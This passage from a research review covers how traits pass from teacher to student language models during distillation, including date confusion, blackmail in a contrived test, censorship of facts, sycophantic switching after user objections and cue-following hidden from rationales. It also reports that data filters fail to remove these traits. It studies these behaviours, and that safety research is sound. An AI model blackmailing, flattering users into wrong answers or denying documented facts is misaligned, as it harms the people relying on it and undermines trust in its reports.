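The student expressed doubt about the date after training on Gemini's responses, but not after training on OLMo's original data. The pattern held for the Kimi and GLM sets, where the students' scores roughly followed their teachers'. When Engels and Nanda mixed Gemini's responses with OLMo's at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share.

Students inherit other features of a teacher's writing in the same way. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) trained students on identical prompts with different teachers, and each student's reasoning became about as long as its teacher's. The student trained with the strongest teacher, Kimi K3, performed worst.

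Next, Engels and Nanda looked for the responses that caused the date confusion. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's response or OLMo's mentioned a date. Engels and Nanda retrained the student after either swapping the responses to these prompts or deleting the prompts.

| Responses to the 734 date-related prompts | Responses to the other 9,266 | Does the student doubt the date? | Score under an invented rule |
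|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Yes | 100% |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Yes, almost unchanged | 100% |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | No | 11% |
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Yes | 89% |
| Deleted | OLMo's | No | 0% |

Replacing 7% of the responses removed the trait, while deleting the same 7% did almost nothing. The last column shows that a very simple rule could produce this result. Suppose the student's level of doubt is a weighted average over its training responses, where Gemini's count as 1 and OLMo's as 0, and a date-related response has 100 times the weight of any other. If OLMo's responses cover the date-related prompts, the average is

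$$\frac{9{,}266}{734\times100+9{,}266}\approx 11\%.$$

If the developer deletes those prompts instead, every remaining response comes from Gemini, so the average stays at 100%. The rule also gives a linear rise when the two sources are mixed at random. It assumes that even Gemini's responses about other subjects carry some trace of the trait, and this assumption needs explaining.

Deleting therefore leaves the student to extrapolate from the rest of the teacher's writing, whereas replacing shows it what to do instead. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports a similar difference for bad answers that experimenters had planted. Deleting half of them lowered the misalignment rate by only about 2 percentage points, to 26.3%, while replacing the same half with good answers lowered it to 14.1%.

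Date confusion should be easy to filter, since a reader can see it in the text. A position bias leaves much less evidence in the text for a filter to detect. If the Gemini result carries over to position bias, a developer who deleted every question on which the teacher had visibly followed a cue might still end up with a biased student.

The second trait was blackmail, measured in a contrived test where the model could use compromising information. Again, swapping the responses removed the trait and deleting the prompts did not, this time for 540 prompts where Gemini or OLMo had played a role in its response. Engels and Nanda think the student picked up Gemini's readiness to play roles, and that this led to blackmail. A developer searching the data for blackmail would have had no reason to look at role-play. Using Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset, all of which one of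 the models had refused, also raised the blackmail rate.

The third trait was negative emotion, which Engels and Nanda measured by repeatedly telling the model that it was wrong. Negative emotion fell when they switched from Gemini's usual prompts to OLMo's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. A trait that a student shares with its teacher can therefore depend mainly on something other than the teacher's responses.

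### What the results rule out

The table sets the seven hypotheses against the evidence on date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Evidence from the Gemini experiments |
|---|---|
| Pretraining fixed the trait, so no SFT data would remove it | Against: the same pretrained model did not show it after learning from other teachers |
| The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Against: the same prompts led to different results with different teachers |
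| Certain prompts cause the trait, however good the responses | Against, for the same reason |
| Subliminal learning | Against: teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts what its pretraining data said about Gemini | Against simple versions: the three traits behaved differently |
| The student adopts the whole character that its training responses suggest | Still possible |
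| Mild examples of the trait escape the filter, and the student generalises from them | Still possible |

The evidence against subliminal learning is good but not conclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and may have more in common than two unrelated models. Engels and Nanda also point out that the students' scores did not simply approach the teachers'. Teachers showed more date confusion than their students but less blackmail.

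Engels and Nanda regard the smooth rise in the random mixtures as mild evidence for the character explanation. The rise seems equally compatible with the mild-examples explanation, since adding more of Gemini's responses would also add more mild examples. When the bias is a response to a cue, the two explanations lead to different fixes. If mild examples are responsible, a more sensitive filter should eventually work. If the student is picking up a general character, such as an assistant that defers to people, it could learn that deference from polite replies that contain no cue.

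### A replication with open models

Another researcher repeated part of this work with open models and a training method that needs less compute because it adjusts only a small set of added weights. The replication used 20,000 prompts from the same OLMo collection. Each student came from a different model family than its teacher, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation.

The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, chose blackmail nearly every time in the blackmail test. The student was Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter chat model.

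| Training data | Student's blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's responses | 25.8% |
| The 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by a Qwen model | 8.7% |

Here too, deleting answers had no effect, while replacing them removed most of the increase. The student still chose blackmail more often than the Qwen model that wrote the replacements, which chose it 2% of the time.

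A Qwen student also picked up negative emotion from Gemma 3 27B after the researcher had deleted 1,011 responses with any sign of it. The student scored 0.68 for negative emotion on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.63 when the researcher deleted 1,988 responses. Both scores were well above that of a student taught by a Llama model. In another run, the researcher deleted every response that mentioned Google or Gemma. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but was just as negative, which is further evidence against the idea that the student adopts what it has read about its teacher.

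In the censorship experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5 9B, which denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on sensitive Chinese topics. The student, a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters, denied about 1% at first and about 35% after training on Qwen's responses, even though the researcher had deleted the four responses, out of 20,000, that were on sensitive Chinese topics. The researcher then added 660 prompts about China to the full set. The student denied 48% of the facts when trained with Qwen's answers and about 5% when trained with answers from a more honest Gemma model.

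The 1% baseline is weak because a small pretrained model has not yet learned to answer questions and may say too little to deny anything. The gap between 48% and 5% better measures the teacher's effect, but it comes from prompts about China. Early follow-up work also suggests that general political content in the 20,000 prompts may explain some of the transfer.

The replication has other limits. The tendency to blackmail did not pass from Gemma to a pretrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose blackmail rate stayed at 0% to 1%. The negative emotion and censorship experiments used training responses without thinking, so only the blackmail experiment involved the kind of written reasoning that reasoning models produce.

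No one has reproduced date confusion, the clearest of the Gemini results. The researcher tested 11 Google models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and found no doubts about the date in 704 responses, so the test was probably too weak. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post found such doubts in two Gemma models, though not many more than in a Qwen model.

### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Deference to users is closer to the cues discussed so far. Blank, Ying and colleagues studied it in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers have released the training data and the model at each stage. In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then objects, for example with "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model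 switches to a wrong answer, averaged over 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after preference optimization and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Preference optimization accounted for almost all of the increase. OLMo's developers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In about half of the 260,000 pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models.

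DPO can strengthen a trait well beyond its level in either teacher. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the student moves. If one teacher, $C$, writes every chosen response and another, $R$, writes every rejected one, the ideal student is

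$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO moves the student towards whatever $C$ does more often than $R$, even if $C$ does it rarely. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\beta=1$, that $C$ gives in to 15% of objections, $R$ to 5%, and the student to 12% before training. A student that fully optimised the DPO loss would give in to 31%. With SFT on $C$'s responses alone, it would give in to 15%.

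Blank and colleagues tested whether this ratio predicts real students. They trained 15 students from OLMo's SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, with different pairs of teachers drawn from nine Qwen, Llama and OLMo models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation among the students ($R^2=0.76$). Some of the pairs show why the ratio matters more than the chosen teacher's own rate:

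| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |

When Qwen3-32B was the chosen teacher, the student ended up nearly three times as sycophantic as Qwen3-32B in one case and about equally sycophantic in the other. The Llama teacher was sycophantic far more often than Qwen3-32B, but its student stayed close to the starting rate of 12.5%.

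The third row reverses the labels of the first. Some of the fall to 0.6% may reflect the student becoming a worse model overall, rather than losing a specific habit. Its accuracy on MMLU was 39%, compared with 58% for the student with the original labels, and it often failed to give an answer in the required form.

Preference optimization does not always increase sycophancy. In the released versions of Tülu 3, another open model, the rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% at this stage. Its preference data contained responses from a large pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

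### How close this is to rationale distillation

Blank and colleagues also used ordinary SFT to train OLMo's SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses alone. The sycophancy rate rose from 12.5% to 21.3%, less than half the increase from DPO. Six other methods that train on a contrast between responses produced rates at least as high as DPO's. The SFT result is more relevant here because most developers use ordinary SFT for rationale distillation. However, the SFT experiment had no control in which a student learned from a less sycophantic teacher, so any further fine-tuning might have caused some or all of the increase.

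At least half of the preference data contained no separate thinking, because the developers had switched off reasoning in the pool of models that GPT-4.1 judged, though those models' responses may still include explanations. In the test, the student had to reply to the objection with a single letter, so it could not explain its answer. The study therefore shows that a teacher's sycophancy can pass to a student, but it does not show whether written reasoning transmitted it or whether the student's reasoning would have mentioned the objection.

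The results also don't extend to the usual cue, in which the user suggests a particular answer. For that cue, the teachers' ratio is an unreliable guide. Blank and colleagues repeated the test with objections that named a wrong option. OLMo switched to a wrong answer in 97.5% of cases before DPO and 96.7% after it. That rate could hardly rise, but the ratio also failed to predict a decrease. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B gave in to such objections at almost the same rate, 59.1% and 57.7%, so a student with the smaller model as chosen teacher and the larger as rejected should have changed little. Its rate fell to 44.3%. Blank and colleagues note that naming an option made every model more sycophantic but left the ranking of models mostly intact.

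### Nothing visible to delete

Blank and colleagues found no example in OLMo's preference data of a model wrongly giving in to an objection. Only 4% of the pairs came from conversations with several turns. In 11 of those pairs, the user corrected a fact, usually one that an earlier response had missed, and both responses did as the user asked.

The chosen responses did not agree with users more often than the rejected ones in general either. Claude Sonnet 5 classified 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones as agreeing with the user's view. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so on its surface the dataset discourages sycophancy.

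More sophisticated filters also failed. One method compares the model's internal activations before and after DPO, then looks for training pairs that point in the same direction as the change. Deleting 30,000 pairs with this method had previously reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%, but deleting 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. Another method selected the 25,000 pairs expected to encourage sycophancy most, but training on them raised the sycophancy rate by less than 3 points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs.

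Students trained on random subsets of the Qwen pairs help explain these failures:

| Number of pairs | Student's sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the released DPO model. Even if all 60,000 deleted pairs had been Qwen pairs, the remaining 65,000 Qwen pairs would have been enough to produce most of the effect. A filter could have worked only if a minority of the pairs produced most of the effect, and apparently no minority did.

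Gemini's date confusion was less diffuse than OLMo's sycophancy, since replacing the right 7% of the responses removed it. But deleting the most suspicious examples removed neither trait. A bias towards the first option could easily be as diffuse as OLMo's sycophancy.

### The null result from finance

By contrast, in the financial reasoning experiment by Yu and colleagues described earlier, the student did not pick up the censorship of its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash. This null result could help the researchers' company, CTGT, because financial firms have hesitated to use anything based on Chinese models, partly for fear of inherited censorship, according to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. But CTGT told Semafor that it built the DeepSeek-taught model only for research and does not use Chinese models in what it sells.

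The measurement looks sound. CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla in the Hacker News thread *Show HN*, reports that the judges' scores correlated at 0.95 with 96 human scores. According to the same post, the student attempted finance problems, and where it made a mistake, the teacher received a hint about it. The student then learned to match the teacher's probabilities over roughly the next 100 tokens. A critic in the thread quotes the company's figures of 220 training prompts and 176 examples, none of which touched on sensitive Chinese topics.

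Other commenters objected that nobody should expect censorship to pass through such narrow data. Gorlla replied that the experiment was meant to test this, since most companies distil models for narrow tasks and some officials worry that censorship still transfers. The experiment is reasonable for that purpose, but it gives little evidence about a student that learns from a Chinese model's answers in general.

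DeepSeek's finance rationales may also have contained especially little of the behaviour. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's earlier R1 model censors. On these prompts, R1 skipped its reasoning and went straight to a refusal or, in 97% of cases, a stock answer favourable to China. If V4 Flash works similarly, its censorship is largely separate from its reasoning, and training a student on its reasoning about options pricing would not pass the censorship on.

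Narrow subject matter is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of a Qwen model to have opposite attitudes to the risk of harming people. Students from other model families picked up the difference from these teachers' correct answers to science and maths questions. A smaller difference remained when the teachers only scored the students' own text, which is closer to CTGT's method. The attitudes were trained in deliberately, so they may have been unusually strong. But the censorship in the open replication was not added deliberately, and it also passed between model families with almost no Chinese topics in the data.

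The amount of training may matter more. CTGT's student learned from a few hundred short passages at most, while the students in the Gemini experiments and the replication learned from 10,000 to 20,000 full responses. In OLMo, training on 10,000 preference pairs raised sycophancy by less than 2 points, and training on 75,000 raised it by nearly 19. CTGT may have stopped training long before any censorship could appear.

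Gorlla plans to repeat the experiment with a Qwen student, which would change the model family but not the amount of data or the subject. A more informative experiment would keep GPT-OSS-120B as the student and train one copy on 20,000 of DeepSeek's finance answers and another on 20,000 of its general answers with the Chinese topics removed. If only the copy trained on general answers became censored, the narrow subject would explain CTGT's result. If both did, the explanation would be that CTGT used too little data.

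## Comparisons of checkpoints: inherited bias or the student's own

A student that follows cues after distillation might have done so with any teacher. Pretraining may already have given it a tendency to adopt any answer the prompt mentions, and distillation may only reveal or strengthen that tendency. The student's cue-following rate would then rise whether or not the teacher was biased, and the inheritance formula would give a result near zero.

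Many developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can use them to find out when a bias appears, without having to train a model themselves. Finding out where the bias came from is harder, because several things usually change between two checkpoints.

### A mechanism that exists before fine-tuning

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, make the most detailed case that the bias is the student's own. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four kinds of cue: an answer suggested by the user, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label. In most tests, the models answered without writing a rationale.

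A language model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find the heads behind cue-following, the researchers ran each prompt with and without the cue. They then reran the cued prompt, but at the point where the answer begins, they replaced one head's output with its output from the uncued run. If the model returned to the correct answer, that head had helped carry the cue's effect. They ranked the heads and replaced the top eight together, mostly on switched answers not used for the ranking.

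| Model | Switched answers that returned to correct |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 44% |

Eight random heads reversed at most about 8% of the switches. The four cues also seem to act through the same heads. In the two models tested, when the researchers left one kind of cue out of the ranking, the chosen heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches that cue caused.

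To test whether fine-tuning had built cue-following into these heads, Gupta and colleagues took the SFT version of Tulu 3, which was fine-tuned from the Llama 3.1 base model, and restored some of the base model's weights in six of its heads. The model chose the cued option on 80% of the test prompts before the change and on 81% to 82% after it. Copying weights can change this behaviour, since copying the SFT model's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed something important, but apparently not the weights that were restored in these heads.

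### Two hundred ordinary examples

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has little practice with chat format, the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's. In that format, the Llama base model chose the cued option on about 22% of prompts that had swayed Llama's tuned version. After Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 200 general assistant examples, none containing a cue, that rate rose to between 86% and 94%, depending on which examples were used. The full Tulu SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, had a rate of 80%. Fine-tuning on 200 examples of computer code also raised the rate, to between 81% and 91%.

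These percentages are high partly because the test used prompts that had already swayed another model. On unselected questions, the cue raised the probability of the cued option by 47 percentage points on average, both after 200 examples and after the full SFT. The eight heads found in Llama's tuned version reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models trained on general examples.

Some of the effect appeared without any training. Placing eight ordinary exchanges between a user and an assistant before the question raised the base model's rate from 22% to 69%. The user and assistant roles mattered more than the text of the exchanges. Without a cue, the model answered 41 questions correctly both with and without role markers in the text. When the cue was added, it switched its answer on 19 of them with the role markers and on none without them.

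The fine-tuning experiment does not rule out a teacher's influence. The Tulu examples include users' conversations with ChatGPT, and the studies of Gemini and OLMo found traits passing through examples that showed no sign of them. Gupta and colleagues did not compare two teachers on the same prompts. But it would be a strange coincidence if the code examples and the general ones had both carried a teacher's tendency to follow cues. The eight exchanges are stronger evidence, because the model's weights did not change, so it can't have learned a habit from anyone.

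### A rise in a stage with no teacher

Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 both end their training with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. The model learns from its own attempts in this stage, so it has no teacher's text to copy. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints from before and after this stage in 13 tests. The cue's effect on the probability of the cued option grew in 12 of them, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. They ranged from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu model, whose weights hardly changed in this stage.

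The data do not support lower confidence as an explanation, even though the same push changes more answers in a less confident model. Confidence on questions without a cue did not fall reliably between the two checkpoints. When the researchers raised confidence in 13 settings by adjusting the models' activations, cue-following tended to fall in seven and rise in six.

A change in attention accounts for much more. The researchers made each checkpoint use the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. For suggested answers, this moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level in both the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They report that the results failed 13 of the pass-or-fail rules they had set for many of their tests, including one for the first round of this experiment in Tulu. A second round with cleaner controls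 gave a clearer result.

A developer who distils a model and then applies reinforcement learning could therefore see cue-following rise for reasons unrelated to the teacher. But pretraining doesn't determine how much the final model follows cues. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B starts from the same base model as Tulu, and cues affected it 15 to 16 points less than they affected the final Tulu model. The two differ in their data, their methods and who wrote their training examples, so the gap could have many causes.

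The researchers also let the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model reason before answering. The cue-following rate fell from 84% to 10% on arithmetic, but only from 92% to 64% on knowledge questions. They then ran a keyword search for mentions of the cue in 109 rationales from Tulu and OLMo models that ended at a cued wrong answer on a knowledge question. The search flagged two rationales, but neither mentioned the cue. A keyword search can miss paraphrases, but the acknowledgement rate must have been very low.

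### Chat format and the July study

Three months earlier, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven kinds of cue on five base models and their instruct versions, which developers have tuned to follow instructions in a chat. They counted the questions on which each model gave the correct answer without the cue but the cued wrong answer with it.

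| Family | Switches, base model | Switches, instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

They concluded that alignment tuning, meaning everything that turns a base model into an instruct model, largely shapes the susceptibility. They had given the base and instruct models exactly the same prompts, including chat markers, so that only the weights differed. But the base models could barely use that format, which made the comparison less fair than it sounds.

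The October study tested six pairs of base and tuned models, from four families, in both formats. These are the cue-following rates on questions that the base and tuned models both answered correctly without the cue:

| Model | Chat, base | Chat, tuned | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 47.5% | 75.1% | 58.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0% | 62.2% | 69.9% | 62.4% |
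| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0% | 37.3% | 70.5% | 25.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19.4% | 77.4% | 33.1% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.9% | 14.5% | 50.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.5% | 14.8% | 24.8% | 7.8% |

Tuning seems to raise Llama's cue-following by 48 points in chat format, but it lowers it by 17 points in plain text. The July counts were low for two reasons. In the October study, four of the base models answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly in chat format, which left few questions on which they could switch answers. Even on those, three of the four almost never followed the cue. Prompt format therefore explains most of the disagreement about behaviour.

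The July study also measured the share of known answers that switched, which doesn't depend on raw counts. In OLMo 2, this share rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. In plain text, however, tuning raised OLMo's cue-following by only 10 points, and the other five models showed no increase. OLMo's plain-text increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored the answers the models wrote instead of the probabilities of the option letters. Most of OLMo's jump probably comes from the chat format too.

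For the July argument, the researchers also looked for a direction in the base models' activations that separated the questions on which the instruct model would switch its answer from those on which it wouldn't, and found only a weak signal. But this test used the same chat prompts, so it may have had the same problem. In the October study, a direction computed within each of the six base models predicted which of that model's answers to new questions would switch.

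The July finding that different cues have different directions can still be right. Within a model, a user's suggestion and a fake earlier answer moved the activations in different ways, and the same attention heads could carry both changes.

For most of these models, a chat-format score from before training is a poor baseline for a distilled student. Users see the increase over that baseline, since they use the model in chat format, but it will appear after almost any fine-tuning that teaches the format. The inheritance formula avoids this problem because both of the students it compares are fine-tuned.

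Qwen's 7-billion-parameter base model readily followed cues in chat format in both studies. Gupta and colleagues note in the July study that Qwen's developers used earlier instruct models to filter the pretraining data and to write some of it. The researchers could not test whether this explains the exception. If it does, the base model had already learned from teachers before anyone distilled another model into it, and its tendency to follow cues was not simply its own.

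### Swapping the training data between base models

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of pretraining and fine-tuning more directly. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for each combination. They called this procedure cross-tuning.

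They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the framing effect. Some of these resemble cues. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked each model what share of a budget to allocate, once in a neutral prompt and once after asking whether the share should be more than 74%. The score for each bias is the normalised difference between the two answers, so each model has 32 scores.

The models' lists resembled each other more when the models shared a base than when they shared instruction data. The researchers measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when a group's members are close to one another and far from other groups. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations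 with ChatGPT.

Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlap considerably. When the researchers used separate scores for each test scenario instead of one average per bias, grouping by instruction data also became statistically significant, with a score of 0.034 compared with 0.066 for grouping by base model. The two main base models differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, which would make them easier to tell apart. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The biases of their retrained models correlated only moderately with those of the originals (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

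The data can still have an effect when pretraining has a larger one. In an invented example, one base model follows a cue 30% of the time after training on the first dataset and 24% after the second, while another does so 14% and 8% of the time. The choice of base model changes the rate by 16 points and the choice of data changes it by 6, so the models would group by base model. But a developer choosing between two teachers needs to know the 6-point difference.

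The size of the data effect also depends on how different the datasets are. Itzhak and colleagues did not choose their datasets to differ in how the writers responded to cues. Blank and colleagues did vary this with their pairs of teachers, and students trained from a single OLMo checkpoint ended up with very different rates of sycophancy.

### Students that keep a remembered answer

Distillation can also strengthen a habit the student already had. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each paper so that it supported a different answer. If a model answered correctly from the original paper and gave the same answer after the edit, they call this evidence bypass. The student was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

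| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, edited paper | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's rationales with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

The more a method improved accuracy on the original papers, the worse it made the student at noticing that a paper had changed. Ordinary rationale distillation with a correctness filter (third row) added about 6 points of bypass compared with training on answers alone. A paraphrase that kept the fact intact hardly affected the distilled student's accuracy, so the students had not become sensitive to edits in general.

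The rationales also got worse after on-policy distillation, with the paper supporting 57.0% of the student's relevant claims, down from 69.8%. The bypass is therefore partly an unstated bias, because a rationale that is supposed to be based on the paper can end with an answer from the student's memory.

Xu and colleagues tested the role of memory by measuring how strongly the untrained student favoured the original answer when it was given no paper. They divided the questions into four equal groups by the strength of this preference. The table also gives the factor by which distillation multiplied the odds of bypass in each group.

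| Student's earlier preference | Bypass before | Bypass after on-policy distillation | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 12% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Second | 16% | 24% | 1.7 |
| Third | 21% | 34% | 1.9 |
| Strongest | 29% | 49% | 2.4 |

The odds rose by a larger factor in groups where the student already had a preference, which suggests that training amplified the student's own bias. If distillation had only taught the student to stick to its first answer, the odds should have risen by a similar factor in every group. The factors are approximate because each group averages over many questions and the students answered different sets of questions correctly.

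The teacher may still have contributed. Both models belong to the Qwen3 family and probably remember many of the same facts, so the questions in the bottom row may also be those on which the teacher had the strongest preference. Testing a teacher from another family would help separate the two explanations. In one variation, Xu and colleagues used a moving average of a model's weights as the teacher, and bypass stayed between 33% and 35%. If they averaged the student's own weights, as is common, most of the rise can occur without a separate teacher, but their description doesn't make clear whose weights they used.

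When the researchers showed the teacher the exact passage that settled each question, bypass fell from 35.8% to 14.8%. This is below the untrained student's 20.1%, so the better-informed teacher was correcting the student and was not a neutral control. The 21-point difference therefore can't all be counted as inherited bias.

### Why the training allows it, and a repair

In the ordinary training data, each question comes with one paper, and the remembered answer often agrees with it. A student can then lower its loss by reading more carefully or by trusting its memory more. Xu and colleagues show this with a small model in which the probability of the original answer is

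$$P = \sigma(u + c\,v).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $u$ is the strength of the student's memory and $v$ is the weight it gives to the paper. The value of $c$ is 1 for the original paper and −1 for the edited one. With some illustrative values:

| | $u$ | $v$ | $P$, original paper | $P$, edited paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 95% | 27% |
| Training strengthens memory | 2 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
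| Training strengthens reading | 1 | 3 | 98% | 12% |

The two kinds of training look identical on the original paper. The difference appears only on the edited paper, which ordinary training data doesn't include.

The repair is to include it. Xu and colleagues train on both versions of each paper and add a term to the on-policy loss:

$$L_{\text{pair}}=\sum_{b\in\{0,1\}}\left[m-s(a^b\mid x^b)+s(a^{1-b}\mid x^b)\right]_+$$

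Here $x^b$ is the question with version $b$ of the paper, and $a^b$ is the answer that version supports. The score $s$ is the student's average log-probability per token for an answer, $m$ is a margin, set to 0.2, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The term is zero once the student prefers the supported answer by at least the margin for both versions. A student that relied on memory alone would rank the two answers the same way for both versions, so it could not meet the margin for both.

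The repaired student had a bypass rate of 25.9%. It regained 66% of the accuracy lost on edited papers and kept 85% of the gain on the original ones. With another dataset and a smaller student, the repair restored between 54% and 62% of the lost accuracy. In the group with the strongest earlier preference, the bypass rate fell from 49% to 35%, still above the 29% from before training.

Both parts of the repair matter. Adding the edited papers without the extra term reduced bypass to 27.2%, but accuracy on edited papers was 38.5%, slightly lower than with no repair. The student had learned to drop the old answer without finding the new one. Training on answers alone, with both versions of each paper, produced 25.3% bypass and 42.0% accuracy on edited papers, almost as good as the full method.

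A student that bypasses evidence gives too little weight to its prompt, which is the opposite of the problem in cue-following. On-policy distillation might even make a student better at resisting a user's wrong suggestion when it can recall the right answer. The rise in bypass is therefore weak evidence about whether cue-following would rise, but it shows that a correctness filter can't stop distillation from amplifying a student's habits.

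### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the student

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) developed a way to look for such amplification inside a rationale. They had a distilled student answer new questions, then calculated each sentence's probability under three models: the teacher, the student before distillation and the student after it. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so long sentences don't automatically score lower.

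With invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.1, the method sorts sentences like this:

| Teacher | Student before | Student after | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 | From the teacher |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 | From the student |
| 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.70 | Boosted |
| 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.70 | Shared |

A boosted sentence is one that neither model was particularly likely to write before training but that the distilled student is now likely to write. In three published students, including two that DeepSeek distilled from its own models, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were most common early in a rationale, where the model analyses the question and plans, and they were more common in correct answers. In the two DeepSeek students, boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers, so distillation seems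 to bring out some unhelpful patterns in the student.

Liu and colleagues did not test any cues, but their method would suit such a test. An experimenter could take the rationales in which a student followed a cue and check whether the sentences favouring the cued option came from the teacher or were boosted. The result would need careful interpretation because the teacher scores each sentence after seeing everything before it. Once a one-sided argument is under way, the teacher may assign a high probability to its continuation even if it would never have started that argument.

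The researchers also used the method to choose training data. For each question they kept the response with the most teacher sentences, and the students' average accuracy rose by 1.7 to 2.5 points. This way of choosing selects the responses that differ most from what the student would have written, so if a teacher has an unusual bias, it might favour the responses that display it.

### Audits without a matched control

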